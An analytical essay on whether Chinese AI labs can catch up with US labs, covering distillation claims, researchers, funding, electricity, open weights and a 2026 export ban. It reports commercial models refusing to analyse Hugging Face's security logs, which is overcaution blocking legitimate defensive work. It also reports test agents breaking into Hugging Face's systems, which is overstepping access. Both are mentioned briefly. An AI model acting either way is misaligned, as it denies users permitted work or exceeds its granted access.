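Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" by Chinese developers. Beijing replied that many AI companies use distillation and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

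Two hundred million exchanges is a lot of data for post-training but little for pretraining. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 400 billion tokens, or 1.4% of what Z.ai used to train GLM-5. Chinese labs therefore couldn't have gotten most of their training data from American models, though they could have gotten a very large collection of worked examples.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. But according to The Business Times, one of Reuters' unnamed sources said that American safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

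Both accounts could be partly true, because a lab can invent its own architecture and still train its model on answers from another lab's model. Outsiders can check only the architecture. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and configuration, but the files don't include the training data. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the published files to count 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with full attention.

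Anthropic can count requests to Claude, but it can't see whether the recipients used the answers for training, tests or ordinary work. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude isn't proof of distillation either, because the internet is full of AI-written text. The late Chinese releases of November 2026 are also hard to interpret, because the limits on overseas compute arrived while defences against distillation were improving. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the distillation claims were "still contested allegations".

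The companies' and agencies' claims deserve some weight, since Anthropic and OpenAI can check their own records and several organisations have reached similar conclusions. But both companies compete with the labs they accuse, and neither the number of exchanges nor the agencies' statement shows how much distillation improved any particular model.

### Can a distilled model pass its source?

Some people think distillation can only improve a model so far, because a model that only imitates another's answers copies its mistakes and has nothing to imitate where the other model fails. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject, though she thinks talent, infrastructure and resources explain much of Kimi K3's success. Her comparison is consistent with GLM-5.2's performance on CAISI's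 unpublished software tasks, which fell short of Z.ai's claims.

A lab that learns from another lab's model also faces an unavoidable delay, because it can't start until it can use that model. Post-training can be quick, as when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same pretrained model for both. But a lab that worked at that speed and started the day an American model came out would still finish about two months behind.

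Reinforcement learning weakens the argument that a distilled model can't surpass its teacher. If a program can check whether a proof is valid or software works, the model can find solutions that its teacher never produced. A developer might use distillation until the model sometimes succeeds, then let it improve from its own attempts. While training and testing Kimi K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can try out tasks. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers, which could make it better overall than any one of them.

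Z.ai's own results show how much post-training can add:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Z.ai attributes all these gains to post-training, but the scores don't show how much came from reinforcement learning and how much, if any, from another company's model. The scores are also for coding and cyber tasks, where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to a legal argument or a business plan, so a lab that distills another company's model may find it harder to surpass that model on such tasks.

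Original architecture helps in a different way, by getting more out of each unit of compute. It doesn't supply solutions to problems that the model's teacher can't solve. Moonshot says Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the difference.

A distilled model can therefore outperform the model it learned from in principle, and probably already does on some tasks. To outperform it on all tasks, a lab needs a strong pretrained model and a great deal of reinforcement learning, both of which take compute. In its technical report, Moonshot similarly warns that if open-weight developers keep refining post-training on pretrained models of about the same size, their results will converge while the best closed models pull further ahead. Moonshot responded by pretraining a much larger model.

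### American labs can use the same methods

A published method is available to everyone. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers with German, Swiss and EU funding, extends the attention method that Moonshot introduced. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies cite Chinese models, though somewhat less often than American models. The leading US labs disclose too little about their current models for outsiders to know which Chinese methods they use, but they can try a method on a small model and adopt it if it works.

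Some methods need changes before another lab can use them. Z.ai's researchers point out that DeepSeek chose the number of parallel attention calculations in V3 to suit the H800, so that number works poorly on other hardware. For GLM-5, Z.ai used a third fewer calculations and made each one larger to compensate. An American lab would have to make similar adjustments, but it would have more chips for the experiments.

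If an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the American lab still has ten times as much effective compute. The Chinese lab gains ground only while it keeps the method secret or the American lab is slow to adopt it. American labs publish less about their methods, so Chinese developers may have to rediscover some of them.

Efficient labs still want more chips, because each gain in efficiency lets them do more with every chip. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

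## Does China have the researchers, money and electricity?

China has plenty of researchers and more than enough electricity for the chips it can get. Money is tighter, especially for start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba and ByteDance have larger budgets, but they would get much more computing power for their money if they could freely buy the best chips. China's large population adds little to its labs' training data.

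### Where top researchers train and work

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is the best-known evidence that the US keeps most of its Chinese researchers. The study used a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at US institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

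The study followed people who were already in the US, so it can't show how many younger researchers never came. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, gives a better idea. It covers 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and compares them with a smaller sample from 2022:

| Share of sampled authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
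| First degree in the US | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 46% | 34% |

China has overtaken the US mainly by training more researchers and keeping more of them. Among authors with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57% in 2022. But the US still attracts far more people from abroad. For every US-trained author working in China, 30 Chinese-trained authors work in the US.

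News reports have also said that the US gained 2,145 researchers in 2025 while China lost 1,729. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 5,903 of the authors trained in China, and about 4,100 now work there. China's "loss" is the difference between those two numbers, so it includes people who left many years ago.

The sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, although according to the study this doesn't change the direction of the US and Chinese results. A more serious limitation is that a conference paper shows research ability but not experience of training a frontier model, and the leading US labs publish little about that work.

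DeepSeek shows what Chinese-trained researchers can do. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, identified 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. It could trace the careers of 271, and 145 of them (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. That was true of only ten of the 31 people credited on all seven papers, so experience abroad may have been more common in the core team.

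Hoover also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is consistent with the 87 out of 100 who stayed in the US, because Hoover began with people who wrote a Chinese company's papers, while Sheehan and Zhuang began with people at US institutions. Neither figure is a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. An analysis by The Economist, reported in *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), comes closer. It found that 12% of Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad had returned in 2019, and 28% in 2025.

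### Returnees and travel limits

Several returnees now hold important jobs. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, founded Moonshot. Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, and Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead ByteDance's model development. Headhunters counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the US to China in the year to April 2026, up from single digits the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026).

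Thirty people is a small number compared with those who remain in the US. Qian puts the Chinese-origin share of top US AI researchers at 35.7%, which would be about 1,250 people in the Carnegie sample alone. But a senior researcher can bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which expensive experiments failed. This knowledge is especially valuable to a lab with few chips, though it goes out of date as the US labs advance.

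US visa policy explains only part of the change. A 2020 order by President Trump restricts entry for some Chinese graduate students and researchers. More recently, his administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But Yang had job offers and several ways to stay. According to Wu's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, his former supervisor recalled that he simply wanted to start a company.

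China is also making it harder for AI researchers to leave. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes rules that let China bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then attracted interest from Meta. Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred the company's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal has reported that, since early 2025, officials have advised top AI experts not to visit the US.

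These limits may keep some researchers in China, but they also have drawbacks. Another company, MiroMind, had arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where they could use more computing power. Liu reports that such arrangements became politically sensitive after the Manus case. Researchers abroad may also hesitate to return if they aren't sure they could leave again.

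### Small labs and the pay gap

China's leading AI start-ups are small. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian. MiniMax had 415 employees, and Moonshot had about 300 when it released Kimi K3. In June 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the size of every department (Liu Xiaojie, 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*). China has enough graduates to fill those jobs, but hiring more researchers will help less if they don't also get more chips for their experiments.

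Qian estimates that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what US labs do. Company accounts also show a large difference. Báo Mới's *Các công ty AI Trung Quốc tìm cách 'săn đầu người'*, drawing on Rest of World, calculates that MiniMax spent about $203,000 per employee in 2025. Z.ai's annualized figure for the first half of 2026 was about $140,000. OpenAI advertises base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000 and also gives its staff shares.

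The pay gap can be much smaller for star researchers. Top packages in China have reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). ByteDance sometimes offers researchers 50% more than OpenAI or Anthropic. But three Chinese researchers in the US told Rest of World that they would stay there even if pay in China were equal. They cited better work-life balance and the chance to work on the most advanced models, according to 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*.

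Chinese labs therefore have enough able researchers, but they have trouble hiring people who have already trained a frontier model, partly because those people want the computing power that US labs can offer.

### Investment, spending and revenue

Stanford's AI Index counts $285.9 billion of private investment in US AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. In July 2025, Mint's *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble* cited an earlier comparison that put the ratio at nearly 12 to one.

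Such counts leave out much of the state's money. China set up a 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) chip fund in 2024 and an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in early 2025. Local governments also subsidise AI companies and data centres. The two national funds will spend their money over many years, and even their combined total is less than a fifth of US private AI investment in 2025.

Private investment figures also exclude what large companies spend on their own data centres. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026, and Tencent's capital spending was about $11 billion in 2024. Together, that is roughly $50 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion in 2025, though Amazon's share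 included warehouses.

US companies spend eight times as much, and their lead in computing power can be even larger. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as many operations per second as a dollar spent on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If US companies bought only B300s and Chinese companies bought only 950DTs, the US companies would get about 27 times as much computing power. The real difference should be smaller, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

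Start-ups have much less to spend. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, this would rent:

$105 million ÷ $2 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 6,000 chips for a year

An estimate cited by Rest of World put the combined AI revenue of six major Chinese companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's in September 2026. 宋's *陸企加價搶矽谷人才 美AI研究環境仍占優* also reports this estimate.

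Chinese start-ups therefore depend on investors, who have been investing more. Moonshot had raised more than $1 billion by December 2025, and DeepSeek's reported valuation reached $58.8 billion in June 2026. But Cheryl Wu, who studies the economics of AI at Yale University and GovAI, a research institute, says Chinese companies still raise far less than their US rivals. One Chinese founder thought his company would be worth at least ten times as much in the US.

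The new limits on renting chips abroad could make money a bigger problem. A lab can rent chips month by month, while its own data centre requires a large investment up front. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Moonshot was already hiring people to procure data centres and combine them with rented cloud services. Liang Wenfeng's remark that chips rather than money were the problem may have been true of DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, but it fits Moonshot less well.

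### Why cheap electricity can't replace chips

China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. This helps to offset the high power use of Huawei's chips. Matching the 4-bit speed of one Nvidia B300 takes almost nine Ascend 950PR cards:

13.5 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 8.7 cards

Those nine cards draw about 5.2 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 for the B300. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $2,700 a year, which is small next to the $40,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for a B300. Some Chinese local governments have also reportedly cut power bills for data centres that use domestic chips. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but the company still has to obtain all nine cards and the memory inside them.

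China can easily power all the AI chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips. If each drew 600 watts, together they would need 0.9 gigawatts, and cooling and networking might double this. Running them all year would then take about 16 terawatt-hours, less than 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 that China generates each year.

Qian objects that China generates less electricity per person than the US and that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. Neither point shows that data centres lack power, because they need spare capacity near the site, which neither figure measures. Qian's stronger argument is that more electricity can't produce more chips.

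An electricity shortage in the US could help China. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered data-centre space. If such delays became common, US labs would get less from their larger supply of chips. Chinese labs would narrow the gap somewhat, though they would still need more chips to use China's spare power.

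### Why population gives little advantage in data

A billion people in China writing 100 tokens a day would produce 36.5 trillion tokens a year, more than the 28.5 trillion that Z.ai used to train GLM-5. But most everyday messages would add little to what a model has already learned, and they rarely contain a proof or a software fix.

Much of this text is also inaccessible. Qian points out that outside companies can't freely collect data from WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, or from the social network Rednote, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share their data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Chinese and US labs therefore pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

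Post-training general frontier models requires expert solutions and checkable tasks, and Chinese labs probably have fewer of these than US labs do, despite China's large population. Qian describes China's industry for producing them as at a very early stage compared with America's, and Chinese labs still buy specialised data. China's many skilled graduates could help the industry grow, and ByteDance's huge collection of videos may already be an advantage in video generation.

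### Many labs or one champion?

Gul argues that having many labs is useful partly because one can succeed unexpectedly. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. US companies that watched only DeepSeek and Alibaba would have missed Xiaomi's rise.

Separate labs can also make different bets. Suppose that each of 12 labs has a 10% chance of finding an important new method in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

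1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The others can then copy it, as Z.ai did with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Methods also spread when people change jobs. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year and that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent.

However, many labs have to share China's scarce chips. At Epoch AI's central estimate of how fast methods improve, a lab with an equal twelfth of the chips would need about 29 months to match what one lab with all of them could train today. The lab with the most chips would need less time, because the shares aren't equal. Still, several labs may use their chips on similar pretraining runs when one larger run would have produced a better model.

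If China had one large AI lab instead of many, that lab could let 12 teams run their own experiments and then use all its chips to develop the best result. It might also reject a good idea that an independent lab would have pursued, and bad management would do much more damage. Having many labs probably makes China more likely to stay a few months behind the leading US labs, and less likely to produce the one very large model that would overtake them.

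The number of serious competitors is already falling. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pretraining. If others drop out, the remaining companies will have less competition for researchers and investment. They may not get many more chips, because a company that stops pretraining its own models may still need its chips to run someone else's.

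## What does releasing model weights do for Chinese developers?

Releasing weights has brought Chinese developers users, a reputation and a great deal of computing power that other companies pay for. It has done much less for their revenue, and there is little evidence that it improves their next flagship model. By 2026, some were keeping their strongest models closed or selling access before releasing the weights.

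### Why give a model away?

Giving away a model costs a Chinese lab less than it would cost OpenAI. The training money is already spent, and a lab with few chips couldn't serve many more paying customers anyway. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) adds that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

By releasing its weights, a little-known start-up can let researchers and investors test its work for themselves. Luong credits open models with helping Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, capital and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day. But investors were keen on AI companies of every kind, and nobody has shown how much of the demand for MiniMax's shares came from its open models.

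Open weights also reassure foreign customers, who can run the model on their own machines without sending data to China. Hugging Face ran a Chinese model this way in July 2026, after agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own hardware (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). But any censorship trained into a model still comes with the weights, and Luong cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

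For a lab short of chips, the most useful effect may be that other companies serve its users. Fireworks, a US company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. If the models on Fireworks averaged 40 billion active parameters, as many as GLM-5 has, a day's work at two operations per parameter for each token would take:

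2 × 40 billion × 40 trillion = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used about that much to pretrain V3. The true figure for hosting is probably a good deal lower, because hosting companies reuse computation on repeated text, and not every model they run is Chinese. Still, no Chinese start-up could easily provide this much computing power itself. The US rule of November 2026 shouldn't stop this hosting, because a host that runs downloaded weights for American customers isn't supplying computing power to a Chinese company. But the customers pay Fireworks, and the developer may get nothing.

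Releasing weights can also hurt rivals. Commey lists cheapening a competitor's product among the private reasons for doing so, along with setting a technical standard. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. American labs have kept growing despite these lower prices. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, though revenue might have been higher without cheap alternatives.

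The Chinese government has its own reason to encourage openness: nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a Chinese company's computers. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers turned to open language models around the time of major US policy events. They counted forks, the copies of a software project that developers make to modify it. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. Other events in AI during the same weeks may explain some of the difference.

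### Who uses Chinese models?

Chinese developers look dominant by some measures of adoption and marginal by others. Luong collected most of these figures:

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads on Hugging Face | August 2025 | Chinese models overtook American ones |
| Ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face | November to December 2025 | Seven were Chinese |
| Published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models | End of 2025 | More than 100,000, the most of any family |
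| Visits to the websites of leading US and Chinese models | August 2025 | 93% went to American models |
| Monthly visits to the two countries' top chatbots | December 2025 | 5.7 billion for ChatGPT, 451 million for DeepSeek |

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once may use it for millions of customers. Downloads are an even worse measure of capability. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance model for captioning videos, adapted from an Alibaba model.

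The count of derivatives has a similar problem because it includes compressed copies and mixtures of existing models, as well as models that someone has trained further for a new task. A hundred thousand derivatives show that Qwen is a popular starting point, but developers haven't necessarily improved it that many times.

Website visits have the opposite bias, because they miss people who use an open model inside another company's product. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where Xiaomi had a share of nearly a fifth, capture some of this use. But their customers are mostly developers who shop around for models, so they don't represent the whole market. Luong also repeats an investor's estimate that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models, but it is too rough to rely on much. Researchers at American companies cite Chinese models, yet Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of them in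 US patents. They suspect that companies leave the models out because of legal and political caution, so commercial use is hard to measure.

Whatever the exact numbers, popularity hasn't brought the leading Chinese companies revenue anywhere near OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### Luong's two loops

Luong argues that this popularity can still become an advantage through two feedback loops. In the first, developers around the world adopt open Chinese models, modify them and publish the results, which gives everyone better models to start from and attracts more developers. In the second, cheap open models spread through China's factories, warehouses and robots. Their use there generates industrial data that nobody can collect from the internet, and developers use that data to build models worth installing in more places.

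Small models connect the two loops. A camera that checks products on an assembly line needs only a small model trained on pictures of that product, which can run on a modest chip, rather than a model like Kimi K3. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. US chip controls would do little to slow progress with small models.

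The evidence is much better for some links than for others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Open weights lead to wide use | Strong, from downloads |
| Wide use leads to modified versions | Strong, from published derivatives |
| Modified versions outperform the originals | Good for small models, weaker for large ones |
| Outside improvements strengthen the next flagship | Mostly conjecture |
| Open models spread AI through industry | Individual examples |
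| Industrial use produces valuable new data | Individual examples |
| Industrial data improves general frontier models | Conjecture |

Jin and colleagues tested the third link by comparing official releases with their modified descendants on standard benchmarks. In every size class, the best descendants repeatedly matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as the models got bigger. Outside developers therefore seem to help least with the large models that compete at the frontier.

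Releasing a model's weights can help it spread further, but the developer may learn less from each user. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do and where the models fail. If someone downloads Qwen and runs it privately, Alibaba learns nothing unless the user publishes something.

For the second loop, Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved just over one million yuan ($140,000) a year. The example doesn't show that data from the factory improved anyone else's model. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". China doesn't clearly lead in using AI either. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the US, although its data for China were less complete.

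Some Chinese scientists think that models will need experience of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. If they're right, factories and robots could eventually matter a great deal at the frontier. No test results so far suggest that this has begun. The second loop explains how China could lead in industrial AI more convincingly than it explains how China could build the best general model.

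### Open against closed isn't China against America

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months in early 2026. This is a different measure from China's lag, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was the best Chinese model for a week that spring, but Alibaba offered it only through its own service, so it couldn't shorten the open-weight lag. In July 2024, the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the open-weight lag at that time was the lag of an American model.

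In early 2026 the top open-weight models happened to be Chinese, so the lag for open-weight models should have been close to the lag for Chinese models. By the release-date method used earlier, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 were 5.7 and 5.0 months behind when they came out. The shorter four-month figure must come partly from a different way of calculating the average, and it isn't evidence that open-weight models were doing better than China's best.

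Cloutier and colleagues also measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new era, and conclude that the time halves with each era. In the era of reasoning models, an updated DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

That's a generous reading of three eras, since six months is well over half of 8.5 months. The comparison also uses a fixed target. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, so the Chinese model had caught up with the model that started the era rather than the frontier. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' own set of tests, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work.

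### American open-weight models

China leads in open weights partly because American companies choose not to release the weights of some stronger models. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, Google could have taken the open-weight lead by releasing the weights of Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scored almost two points higher on Epoch AI's index.

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been on the wrong side of history. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8, while an open Qwen model released 11 days earlier scored 145.8. Epoch AI estimates that the Qwen model took almost the same amount of compute to train. OpenAI had designed its model to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which probably explains some of the difference. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed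 model that scored 150.0, so the models it gave away were useful but well below its best.

Meta has moved away from open weights. It withheld the largest version of Llama 4 in 2025 and released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Luong reports that Meta changed course partly because Chinese labs had used Llama to speed up their own work. Nvidia has a stronger incentive to stay open, because it sells the chips that people need to run free models. It released Nemotron 3, an open-weight model for agents, in March 2026. American companies could compete harder in open weights, but those with the best models have the most revenue to lose.

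### The June 2026 ban

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). This gave foreign customers a reason to want models that nobody could withdraw. The order covered even foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, call it the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it.

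Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

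The Commerce Department soon lifted the ban. A letter of 26 June let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers abroad the next day.

James Lewis argues in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the episode helped Chinese suppliers because it showed European and Asian customers that Washington could cut them off without warning, whereas no country can suddenly disable an open model they have already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

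The argument is plausible, but Lewis gives no figures on customers who switched. He also claims, without a source, that China already has the larger share of the global AI market, though the available figures on revenue and website visits suggest otherwise. Even a rise in the use of Chinese models that summer would be hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out at about the same time and were better than their predecessors.

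Chinese models aren't perfect insurance either, because Beijing could restrict its companies' future releases, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. A customer could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, but would fall further behind the frontier every month.

### A partial retreat

Chinese companies may close their models before Beijing asks them to. Alibaba, whose open models have the most derivatives, released Qwen3-Max only as a paid service in September 2025 and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026. It continued to publish the weights of smaller models. This resembles OpenAI's approach of attracting developers with open models and selling access to closed ones.

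Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began selling access to the model, whereas DeepSeek had released R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A delay of a week or two makes the developer the only seller while interest is highest. A model's size also protects the developer's sales, since few customers have the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3.

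Developers can also use licences to limit what others may do with published weights. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted in this way but the next two Kimi models as unrestricted, so terms have not steadily tightened.

Moonshot's prices have changed more clearly. The January comparison assumed three input tokens for every output token. On the same assumption, Kimi K3 costs:

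(3 × $3 + $15) ÷ 4 = $6 per million tokens

That is five times the price of Kimi K2.5 and more than GPT-5.2 cost in January. Other Chinese labs' models are still very cheap. UK AISI estimated in July that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Can openness pay for the next model?

Open weights could help a lab reach the frontier by freeing its chips. Suppose a lab uses 40% of them to serve users, and outside companies take over half of that work. The share left for research and training would rise from 60% to 80%, an increase of a third. If better methods halve the compute a model needs every eight months, that increase is worth:

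8 × log₂(1.33) ≈ 3.3 months of progress

That would be a considerable gain for a lab about six months behind. But the lab would lose the revenue from its paying users, and it would gain no chips from people who would never have become its customers.

Chinese labs also learn from one another, but they could do much of this by publishing papers while keeping the weights closed. The weights mainly help companies that want to skip pretraining and adapt somebody else's model. Releasing them brings more companies close to the best Chinese model without improving that model, and American labs can download them too.

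Someone still has to pay for pretraining. At DeepSeek's costs for V3, the pretraining compute estimated earlier for Kimi K3 would cost about $30 million. Compute rose an estimated sixfold from Kimi K2 to K3, and another increase of that size would bring the cost of the final run to about $180 million, more than Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025. That excludes failed experiments, salaries and the chips needed to serve users.

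Alibaba is better placed than Moonshot or Z.ai to make money from open models, because it can rent out the computers that run them. Even so, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Alibaba's quarterly earnings, announced in August, fell as it invested heavily in AI. A start-up without a cloud business has to sell access to its own models or persuade investors that it will do so later. Releasing weights for free helps persuade investors, but it also lets any hosting company undercut the start-up's own service.

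## How did Japanese and Korean carmakers catch up?

Toyota took about 30 years from its first vehicle to match the productivity of American carmakers, and another 43 to outsell General Motors (GM). Hyundai took 36 years from its first car to come within a point of Toyota in a leading survey of faults in new cars. Both companies had a protected home market and borrowed foreign technology. But other carmakers had the same help and stayed dependent on foreign partners or went bankrupt.

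### Japan's small, protected market

In 1950 Japan made 31,597 cars and trucks, little more than the US industry made in a day. *Manufacturing Innovation*, Cusumano's summary of his history of Nissan and Toyota, traces their later efficiency to this low output. American factories kept costs down by making huge numbers of identical parts on specialised machines, which four Japanese companies sharing such a small market couldn't do.

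Japan's government kept its carmakers in business by limiting imports to about 1% of the market after the postwar US occupation. It protected the market until the mid-1970s, and high prices covered the companies' high costs. They still had to compete with one another, because six more companies had entered by the early 1960s. The trade ministry wanted fewer, larger carmakers, but most companies refused to merge.

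Much of the early technology came from abroad. In the 1930s Nissan bought an American truck design and the machines to build it, and a dozen American engineers spent two years setting up production. In the 1950s Nissan built British Austins under licence, and Hino built French Renaults. Licensed foreign models made up 30% of Japanese car production from 1953 to 1959.

Toyota couldn't afford such a package when it started. Its founder copied a Ford chassis, a Chevrolet engine and a Chrysler body, and the first truck broke down on the way to the showroom. Toyota expected to change its designs often, so it bought general-purpose machines that it could adapt cheaply to new models.

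### How Toyota cut costs and defects together

A press makes a body panel by squeezing sheet steel between two shaped blocks called dies. To make a different panel, workers have to change the dies, which used to take Toyota two or three hours. By 1962 the company had cut this to 15 minutes, and by 1971 to three minutes. It did this by automating parts of the job, training specialist teams and preparing the next dies while the press was still running.

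Suppose a press makes ten panels a minute, and managers will accept losing a tenth of its time to die changes. If a change takes three hours, each run has to last 27 hours and produce 16,200 identical panels. That would have been enough for half the vehicles Japan made in 1950. If a change takes three minutes, each run can be as short as 270 panels.

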